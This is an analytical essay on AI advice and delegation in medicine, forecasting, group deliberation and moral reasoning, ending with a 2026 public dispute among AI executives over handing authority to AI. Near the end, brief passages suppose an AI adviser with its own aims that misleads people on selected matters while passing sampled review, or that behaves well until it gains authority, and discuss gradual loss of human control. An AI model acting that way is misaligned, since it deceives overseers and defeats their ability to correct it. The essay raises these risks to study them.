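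It is much harder to prove that AI caused the fall. The study was observational, so the researchers compared two periods but did not randomly choose which doctors would be exposed to AI. Every centre used AI at some point, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it. The doctors were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, counting those with AI. They may have looked less carefully because they were tired or rushed, or the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas.

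Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than before the AI arrived, although randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that AI could not make up for it, but a heavier workload or a change in patients would also have lowered detection, both with and without AI. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over more than 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark something, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

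A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI. Until someone does this, the Polish results are a serious warning but not proof that using AI weakens doctors' skills.

The two tools may also affect skill differently. AI Consult commented after clinicians had recorded their own judgement, so they could learn from where its comments differed. The colonoscopy system marked the screen while the doctor was still looking, which may have given the doctor less reason to search.

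### When a pair beats the better of the two

AI advice can improve a person's decisions and still give worse results than letting the AI decide alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

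When people were better than the AI, pairing them with it improved on their results alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Pairs tended to do worse at decisions than at creative tasks such as writing, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

A simple model explains why a good AI is hard to improve on. Suppose it is right in 90% of cases. A doctor wrongly overrules a share x of its correct answers and corrects a share y of its mistakes:

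accuracy of the pair = 0.9(1 − x) + 0.1y

If the AI is right in 90% of cases, a doctor working with it will be more accurate than the AI alone only if the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects is more than nine times the share of its correct answers that the doctor overrules. A doctor who corrects half of the mistakes must overrule fewer than 5.6% of the correct answers. If the AI is right in 99% of cases, that limit falls to 0.5%. The doctor can be less accurate than the AI overall, but has to know when it is wrong.

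*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it, presumably because they asked it too little or did not believe its answers.

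*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) still describes human-AI pairs that do better than either partner alone as rare. Chakravorti and colleagues had more success with markets in which people and algorithms bet on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. These mixed markets were about as accurate as algorithms alone, or better, except in marketing and education. However, the team tested only five findings in each field, and their algorithms were much simpler than today's language models.

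Dividing the work may be better than having a person and an AI make every decision together. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, AI decided whether each scan needed one radiologist or two, and it marked suspicious areas. This approach detected 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% less reading work. The trial did not test AI alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

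### Over-reliance and Utah's staged delegation

Doctors can also trust AI too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after telling them that an AI had assessed each one. Some of the supposed AI assessments were deliberately wrong. When the assessment was right, radiologists at all levels of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for the least experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

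Relying on a doctor's signature as a safeguard is therefore risky. A doctor who accepts nearly all of an AI's advice catches few of its mistakes but still takes the blame for the ones they miss. Over-reliance and deskilling can also reinforce each other, since people who rarely decide for themselves become worse at noticing bad advice.

Utah is trying to hand prescribing decisions to AI gradually. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed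 another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

This goes beyond advice to delegation. The short list of treatments may protect patients more than the reviews do. If physicians found no serious error among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, a standard rule for a 95% upper confidence limit). That may be acceptable for acne cream but not for chemotherapy, where a careful state would need far more cases before loosening its checks. Regulators could also test whether reviewers are still paying attention by inserting a few prescriptions known to be wrong.

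### Crowds with the same adviser

Advice that makes each person more accurate can make a group less accurate. The average of many forecasts is usually better than most of the individual ones because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If everyone consults the same AI, they may all make the same mistake.

Suppose 100 people make independent forecasts with a typical error of 10. The typical error of their average is 1 (10 ÷ √100). Then suppose an AI adviser halves each person's error to 5, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they all heard the same advice. The typical error of their average is now 5 × √(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 3.6, more than three times as large as before, even though each person's forecast is more accurate.

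Schoenegger and colleagues found some evidence of this. When the Bitcoin question was excluded, people with the noisy assistant made smaller individual errors than the control group, but their median forecast had nearly twice the error. The median forecast improved with the superforecasting assistant. However, when the Bitcoin question was included, the noisy group had the best median forecast, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about crowds.

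Groups of AI forecasters also benefit from diversity. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, let groups of three models read one another's forecasts and revise their own. Groups of models from different companies improved by about 4%, although the gain was statistically significant only when all three had the same background information. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve. A government that wanted a second opinion would therefore learn little by asking the same system again. It could do better by asking a different company's system, or by collecting people's own forecasts before showing them the AI's.

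### Predictions that change choices

Most advice is about the outside world, but AI can also predict what the person asking will do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether such a prediction changes people's choices even when they don't know what the AI predicted. Their main experiments used Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory.

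1. Box A contains $1. Box B contains either $3 or nothing.
2. Participants hear that an AI has already predicted their choice. If it predicted that they would take only Box B, that box contains $3. If it predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B is empty.
3. They choose Box B or both boxes, knowing that their choice can no longer change what is inside.

Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B, giving $4 instead of $3 if Box B is full and $1 instead of nothing if it is empty. Yet in an experiment with 601 people, 42 to 45% of those who believed that an AI had predicted their choice took only Box B, compared with 15% of those who were told that a random device had filled the box. No AI had actually made a prediction. Across the first two experiments, belief in the prediction reduced average earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on whether Box B was full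 or empty.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to take only Box B. Some think there is good reason to do so if the predictor is nearly always right, because people who leave the dollar behind then usually end up richer. If p is the chance that the predictor is right, taking Box B alone brings an expected 3p dollars here and taking both brings 1 + 3(1 − p), so this reasoning supports taking one box only when p is above 2/3. Participants thought on average that the AI was right about 62% of the time, and those who took one box were no more confident in it than those who took two. Many who took one box therefore seem to have given up a dollar for no good reason on either view.

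Another experiment repeated the choice over five rounds and showed participants the result each time. In one group, the supposed AI always predicted that participants would take both boxes. In the last round, 31% of this group still took only Box B, twice the share in the earlier random condition. The AI's predictions became more accurate across the experiment, from 51% to 59%, because people changed their behaviour to fit them, though an observer might have concluded that the AI was learning.

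People respond to human predictions in the same way. In imaginary situations such as a job interview, 37% chose the equivalent of Box B alone after a human expert's prediction, 27% after an AI's and 11% with no prediction. But AI could make many more predictions about each person. A student who learns an AI has predicted that she would drop out of engineering might never apply, and the prediction would then look correct. The experiments involved small sums and imaginary situations, so they can't show how often this would happen with such an important choice. If it happened often, AI could weaken people's agency even without giving bad advice.

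### Advisers better than any human

Stronger AI will probably give better advice than the assistants in these experiments, but the size of the improvement is hard to predict from the results. GPT-4 Turbo made ordinary people about a quarter more accurate at questions they mostly knew nothing about. A much better system could help experts too, if they used its advice.

People will find it harder to improve on such advice. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting to chess, where people could improve on a computer's play for about ten years from 1994, until computers became far stronger. The model of the overruling doctor also implies that the more often the AI is right, the more certain people must be before they overrule it. A person might still notice something the AI was never told, such as a patient's fear of an operation. They could then add this to the question and let the AI answer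 again, which is safer than overruling it.

Checking the AI will also become harder. At Penda, physicians decided what counted as an error. If an AI understood medicine better than they did, they might mark its best decisions as mistakes. Researchers would then have to judge it by what happened to patients, which takes many more cases, as Penda's follow-up calls showed. Forecasts are easier to judge because they can be compared with what happens, however skilled the forecaster is. But a forecast about the next 50 years takes 50 years to check, and a forecaster who does well on short-term questions may not do well on long-term ones.

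None of these experiments tested an adviser with aims of its own. The noisy assistant gave poor advice, but it wasn't trying to steer anyone. A system that had such aims and was better than any human could give excellent advice on thousands of small matters and mislead people on the few that affected its aims. Its record would look almost perfect, and a weekly sample like Utah's would probably not include the misleading advice. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to give such a system authority over important decisions.

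People also still have to decide what they want, even with better advice. An AI could calculate exactly how likely a treatment is to prolong a patient's life and how much pain it would cause, but the patient would have to decide whether the extra time is worth the pain. The AI could predict that choice as well, but Naito and Shirado's results suggest that it should let the patient decide before mentioning that it has a prediction.

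## The Habermas Machine and AI help for group decisions

Unlike a patient deciding alone whether extra time is worth the pain, a country setting its voting age or asylum rules has to decide for people who want different things, and a more accurate forecast will not make them agree. Some look for agreement through citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of the public discusses an issue, but these are slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine to see whether it could find common ground faster, and eventually for far more people. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together freely and as equals can come to agree.

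### How the machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for groups of about five people that takes about 15 minutes per question.

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
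3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several statements, which the participants then rank themselves.
5. Participants privately criticise the statement that comes top, and the machine writes new versions that take the criticisms into account.
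6. Participants rank the new versions and choose between the old winner and the new one.

To see how the voting rule works, suppose there are three draft statements. Statement A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would lower it for local elections first, and C would keep it at 18.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
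| Cleo | B | A | C |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Schulze method instead compares the statements in pairs. B beats A by two votes to one, because Ben and Cleo prefer it, and beats C by two to one, because Ana and Cleo prefer it, so B wins. Pairwise results can also form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With three statements, the method then in effect ignores the narrowest of the three victories. The method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16 drafts.

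In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit this simulated election more than the drafting with producing statements that groups endorse.

### What the experiments found

The study had 5,734 participants from the UK. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one random member of each the mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for statements that the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs, since no professional mediators took part. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, although participants still endorsed them more after the researchers accounted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The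 machine had a bigger advantage in speed, taking seconds to write a statement instead of several minutes.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. However, groups seem to have converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may have come from mediation in general.

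People in the minority made up 29% of the average divided group, and an analysis of the text found that their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the machine's first statements. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36, above their share of the group. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%.

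The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion across the groups moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
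| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for the first two. Views on Brexit did not change, but a minority position on asylum became a majority one after about 20 minutes of discussion. The researchers found no clear sign that groups shifted more when the machine's statements leaned to one side of the group's own opinions. But every group used the machine and nobody heard expert testimony, so the assembly cannot show whether people would have changed their minds in the same way after an ordinary discussion.

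### Agreement is not accuracy

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a statement that is false. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They reply that common ground need not mean shared belief. A statement can record what a group agrees on and where it still differs, and people may accept it because they think the process was fair. This is a good answer for questions about values. For questions of fact, their follow-up suggests giving participants balanced briefings or an AI expert that can look things up.

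To test whether AI helps groups find the truth, researchers can give them a task with a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some facts that the others lacked. Those facts alone would have led each member to pick a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. In some groups, an AI facilitator that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early favourites. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without AI.

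Part of this gain may come from more agreement, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the facilitator made unanimous votes much more likely. Groups with a shared facilitator also shared more of the crucial private facts than groups without AI. Groups in which the AI messaged each member privately did not share significantly more of these facts, yet they did just as well as groups with a shared facilitator. It would help to know how often each kind of group agreed on the wrong candidate.

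### Deliberation without conversation

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that this counts as deliberation. He argues that people come to understand one another's values through friction, and criticizes the researchers for not measuring trust, empathy or respect. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design limits people to producing opinions and rating statements. A language model even wrote most of the questions, and researchers removed the unsuitable ones. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, asks what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce.

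Tessler and colleagues concede that people may lose the chance to build trust, and that a policy may fail in practice without it, but they point out that privacy lets people say what they think without worrying about what others think of them. They also ask critics to consider people outside the assembly, since meeting face to face may be richer for its 100 members but do nothing for the millions who have to live with its decision.

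AI can also help people talk to each other instead of replacing the conversation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked with a chatbot that asked about their views without steering them. Their later group discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality than those of people who had reflected alone or not at all. The improvement was largest in groups that disagreed. The gain is small, but this approach keeps what Sætra values. It also partly answers the complaint about empathy, since people who had used the chatbot reported more empathy towards those who disagreed with them.

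*Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that a mediator can now handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back, so human attention has become the bottleneck. But AI groups may agree far too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of real people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human ones, and their consensus did not indicate whether they were right. The gap in full-consensus rates was still 34 to 44 percentage points in two follow-up analyses meant to make the comparison fairer, for example by allowing for people who never posted. A government that relied on such representatives could mistake their agreement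 for agreement among the public.

### Who runs the mediator

A mediator that drafts the text has power over the result, even if nobody means to use it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, another Google DeepMind team (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed, but they did change where the money went. With one kind of facilitator, the share for a women's rights charity was 5.5 percentage points lower than without AI.

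The researchers had not told the facilitators to favour any charity. One likely cause is that the AI kept restating people's suggestions, which made unusual ones seem more reasonable. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the balance of participation had not changed. Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor test of a mediator, and an operator who wanted to steer a group could probably do so while its members felt well treated.

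Palomo Hernández also asks why Google would build such a tool, and suggests that showing a beneficial use of AI could weaken public demand for regulation. The question about motives is fair, but it doesn't affect the results, and the company's researchers also published the unfavorable ones.

Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run a mediator, but they suggest safeguards that would make steering easier to detect. Participants could see how the machine predicts they will rank each statement and correct its mistakes. For 1,000 people, the machine could write a statement for each of 100 tables of ten, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results. People could check the text at each stage, which nobody can do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. However, if each table's statement included only what most members thought, a view held by three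 people at every table would be lost at the first stage.

Participants can also try to steer the result. In the voting-age example, Ana could exaggerate her opinion so that the machine predicts she would rank B last. C would then beat B, B would still beat A, and A would still beat C, each by two votes to one. All three would be tied, so A would now have a chance of winning, but so would C, which Ana likes least. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes sincere participants, and that people might learn to manipulate it once real decisions depended on it.

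### Public uses in 2025 and 2026

Governments mostly use AI for more routine tasks than mediation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a study, carried out with the OECD, of 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were sorting large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating.

The best-known American case is Bowling Green, Kentucky, which asked residents in 2025 what the city should become. According to PBS, nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city's population, took part over 33 days and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas. *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, by Jigsaw, the Google unit that supplied the AI, says that the system turned 3,940 ideas into a public report in minutes. Staff could have read all the ideas in about 66 hours at a minute each, so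 the AI saved time on work that was feasible without it. A tenth of a city is an excellent turnout for a consultation, but the participants chose to take part and may differ from the other residents.

AI could make that problem worse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen a real system, so experience might change their minds. If it didn't, the people who trust AI least would be underrepresented in assemblies that use it.

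### From mediation to moral advice

The Habermas Machine takes people's values as they are and looks for wording they can share. Some philosophers hope that AI could also help people think about what to value. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral adviser". They started from an old idea in ethics, that the right judgement is that of an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts, has no personal stake and is always consistent. No human comes close to this ideal, but software might come closer. The user would state their principles, and the adviser, which would have no morality of its own, would work out which choice best fits those principles.

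Suppose someone wants to eat in a way that is better for animals and the climate. Replacing beef with chicken cuts emissions, but it takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one steer, so more animals are killed. An AI adviser could explain this conflict, which many people have never noticed, and ask the person how much each aim matters to them. It could also point out if their answer is inconsistent with what they said about eggs in an earlier conversation.

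Such an adviser would serve bad principles as efficiently as good ones. It might also make people passive, a moral form of deskilling. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers therefore proposed a "Socratic" assistant in 2020 that would question users about their reasons and leave them to reach a conclusion. Revel's chatbot worked similarly, and her results give the idea some early support, at least for the quality of discussion.

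Forethought, a research organisation whose members think a good future may be hard to reach even with abundance, wants people to develop AI tools for reasoning and coordination before riskier uses of AI. It proposes assistants that help people reflect before important decisions, facilitators that identify what a group really disagrees about, and agents that negotiate for the people they represent. The argument for urgency is that AGI could force societies to settle large moral questions quickly, such as whether AI systems have rights or who may claim resources in space, and good advice that arrived ten years later would be of little use. But companies may not build these tools in time without encouragement, because AI has improved fastest where results are easy to check, as Hassabis noted about mathematics and coding, and the results of moral reasoning are among the hardest to check.

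### Checking advice that has no agreed answer

Moral advice usually contains claims that people can check. An argument for shorter prison sentences may depend on whether released prisoners commit new crimes, which researchers can study. They can also test an adviser for consistency by asking the same question with the two sides' names swapped, or with the options in a different order. If the answer changes, something irrelevant has affected it. An adviser can pass these tests and still give bad moral advice, since a fanatic can be accurate and consistent.

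Another check is to have a second AI look for flaws in the advice. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI critics helped people find more errors in summaries of texts. But people can't check a moral argument against an original text, as they can a summary, so a persuasive critic might talk them out of a sound conclusion.

Researchers could also ask people whether they still endorse the advice months later, after hearing the best objections. Lasting endorsement is close to what "better judgement" means for choices with no correct answer, but an adviser could also produce it by shaping people's values. Randomly assigning people to different advisers would help to detect this. Suppose 1,000 citizens consider the same question, half with one company's adviser and half with another's. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second end up in favour, much of the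 difference must come from the advisers. Matching results would be some evidence against such influence, unless both systems learned the same bias from similar training data.

In a harder test, researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1750 and ask it about slavery, which most governments then allowed and a few writers condemned. A good moral reasoner should side with those writers, and for good reasons. But this test works only if present-day morality is right, and it covers only questions that people have since settled, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about questions that divide people now.

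Since none of these checks is conclusive, following moral advice is safer when people can undo the result. If a parliament passes a law on an AI's recommendation, it could give the law an expiry date and let those who have lived under it decide whether to renew it. That would work for a change to the voting age. But it would be much harder to take back legal rights from millions of AI systems, or to reclaim resources in space that someone already controls.

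## The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The argument was hard to follow because some claims came from anonymous sources and people used "handing over" to mean anything from letting a car drive itself to letting AI govern.

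### On the record and off it

Two executives objected to handing society over to AI before the report that started the dispute, though neither named Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, that a gradual handover of society's future to AI was a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). On 22 November, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Wang's post and Altman's remark that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose all control over the future to get it.

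The news site Axios made that connection on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, cites unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, said on the record that this view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though only some of them welcome the prospect. Ball works for a rival of Anthropic, but he was not necessarily speaking for OpenAI. Ball (2026) explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that his team's blog gives only its authors' opinions.

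Mills relied on Dario Amodei's public remarks for his views. In a New York Times interview in February, he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which is a recommendation. In 2024 he said that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around, which is a prediction. In his 2024 essay he also imagined an economy in which AI systems give people resources for whatever the AI thinks worth rewarding, but only as one possibility. Mills adds that Amodei expects many cases where people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. She also cites an Anthropic slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but the slide is several years old and is weak evidence of what the company believes now.

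Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called governance by AI a terrible idea, but said he had mixed views on the separate matter of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the site stood by its report.

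By 26 November, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had sided with Amodei against the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). But in September he had warned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control, according to *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

Axios's report and Amodei's denial could both be true. The headline was about surrendering free will, but the anonymous sources described employees who favour giving up some authority. Amodei denied that he himself favours surrendering free will, which does not show what his staff think. No named employee in Mills's report defends giving up some authority, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees favour it or what kind of authority they mean.

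### Four ways to hand over a hospital bed

People can give AI very different amounts of power over the same decision. Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. An AI estimates that the bed would raise an 85-year-old man's chance of survival from 30% to 70%, and a 40-year-old woman's from 60% to 80%.

1. If the hospital uses the AI for advice, the doctor on duty sees these estimates and chooses a patient.
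2. If it delegates a task, the doctor still chooses, and the AI arranges the transfer, the equipment and the staff.
3. If it delegates a decision that it can reverse, the AI chooses the patient by a rule the hospital has set. A doctor can overrule the choice, and the hospital can end the arrangement.
4. If it transfers final authority, the AI also chooses the rule, and nobody can overrule or replace it.

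Which patient gets the bed depends on the rule. The bed adds 40 percentage points to the man's chance of survival and 20 to the woman's, so he gets it under a rule of saving the most lives. But if he would live another 5 years after surviving and she would live another 40, the bed adds an expected 2 years to his life (0.4 × 5) and 8 to hers (0.2 × 40), so she gets it under a rule of saving the most years of life. Even if the AI's estimates were perfect, the hospital would still have to choose between the rules.

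The hospital can reverse the arrangement next month by taking back its authority, but some effects, such as the death of a patient waiting for a bed, are permanent. A doctor therefore needs time to object before a bed is filled, and someone has to review past choices for bad patterns.

Amodei's distinction covers tasks and government but leaves out most decisions in between. Choosing between patients is more than a task, because those not chosen lose out, but it is much less than governing a country. His February remark about life-critical cases fits such decisions well. Altman and Wang reject giving society's future to AI, but their remarks quoted here are compatible with a hospital letting AI allocate beds under supervision. Castro likewise suggests that the executives differ less in practice than in rhetoric.

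AI research is a harder case. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. The research includes tasks, such as writing code to a specification, but also decisions, such as how to train the next model. That choice affects every later decision, because people may come to rely on a system whose aims they did not choose. Amodei wrote that the company does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, and that limits may be necessary, but he did not say where to set them.

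### The lives lost by refusing

The best argument for handing over some decisions to AI is that it could prevent deaths. Suppose 3,000 patients a year need a bed in the hospital's intensive care unit. If 20% of them die when doctors allocate the beds and 18% die when the AI does, 60 more patients die each year with the doctors in charge. Letting doctors overrule the AI may not prevent those deaths, because people who work with a more accurate system often make its results worse.

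The argument requires only that the AI make fewer fatal mistakes than the people it replaces, not that it be wise or free of mistakes. Mills reports that its defenders apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less, if at all, once the evidence shows that machines are safer. On this view, refusing to hand over a decision is also a decision, and anyone who insists on human control should be able to explain to 60 families why it was worth the lives lost.

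But this argument supports delegating the choice of patients, not transferring final authority. The hospital can save the 60 lives and still keep the power to change the rule or remove the system. A defender of a more permanent transfer could reply that keeping this power also leads to deaths, because after one widely reported mistake, politicians might switch off a system that was saving many people. Governments do sometimes limit their own power for this sort of reason, as when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. But central bankers serve fixed terms, and a legislature can change the law that gives them their power, so the example supports making authority slow to take back, not impossible to take back.

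The argument is also strongest where people agree on what a good result is. Deaths are easy to count, and nearly everyone wants fewer of them. With prison sentences or school curricula, people would have to agree on what counts as a better result before they could show that AI produced one.

### Legitimacy and self-determination

Amodei's main objection to government by AI is that the case against autocracy applies equally to it, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. An autocrat might choose better policies than a parliament but would still lack the right to impose them. The philosopher David Estlund argues more generally in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone authority over them.

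At the hospital, legitimacy depends on who set the rule and whether patients can challenge it. A family that objects to a rule of saving the most years of life can complain, sue or vote for a government that would change it. They could do none of this effectively against an AI with final authority. But if a parliament openly voted to let AI allocate beds, with a right of appeal and an expiry date, the system would be more legitimate than many rules that hospitals use now. The objection about legitimacy applies fully when nobody authorised the transfer, or when later voters cannot undo it, because people alive today cannot consent for future generations.

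Self-determination is a separate concern, because people may want to make a choice themselves even when a perfectly legitimate system would choose better. How much they would give up to do so depends on the choice. Few patients would accept a higher risk of death so that a human could assign intensive care beds, but many would still want to decide for themselves whether to have intensive care. Citizens might also refuse to let AI elect their government, however well it chose, because taking part is much of what they value in an election.

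In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely takes the objection about legitimacy further, arguing that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build AGI at all, and that nobody voted to build it. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it uses to train Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Lovely compares this to an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to letting governments have a say in its use.

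Lovely is guessing when he says no public would vote to build AGI, and many voters might accept the risk to get the cures. His criticism of Amodei's timing is harder to answer. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February that representative governments could eventually have input into Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. Yet in November he wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency. Slowness is sometimes part of what makes a decision legitimate, and Amodei wrote in June that governments often have good reasons to avoid using their powers hastily. In his defence, he has called for joint oversight by several democratic governments, because he fears that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

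### Taking authority back

A hospital can have the legal right to take back decisions from an AI without being able to do so. After ten years of AI assigning beds, the doctors who used to do it may have retired, and ambulance services may depend on the software to know where to go. Reversible delegation would then have become final authority without anyone voting for the change.

The hospital could keep its doctors able to take over from the AI by having them assign the beds one day a month. If the AI saves 60 lives a year, this would mean saving only about 2 fewer (60 × 12/365). Practising on records of past patients would sacrifice no lives, but it would be less realistic. Either way, the hospital would have to keep paying the doctors, and a manager looking for savings will notice that they almost never overrule the AI.

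In July 2025 Altman described a future in which society relies on AI that it can't really understand and drifts in a strange direction without anyone meaning harm. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, of the three dangers he listed, this was the only one he offered no reassurance about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the same worry about a loss of control that nobody chooses, which a public vote against a handover would not prevent.

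### Proving that the AI is better

The argument from better outcomes applies only when people can show that the outcomes are better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%, researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group. One hospital with 3,000 patients a year would take four years to run the trial, and its AI would probably be obsolete by then. Twenty such hospitals could finish in about ten weeks, though in practice they would need somewhat longer. Giving one patient a bed leaves fewer for others, so researchers would have to compare whole hospitals or weeks instead of individual patients.

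People can test an AI on decisions that are made often and have results they can measure within months. They can't run such a trial for a decision that a country makes once in a generation, such as whether to go to war. Even after a good trial, an AI that did well in ordinary winters might fail in an epidemic. An AI with aims of its own might also behave well until it had the authority it wanted.

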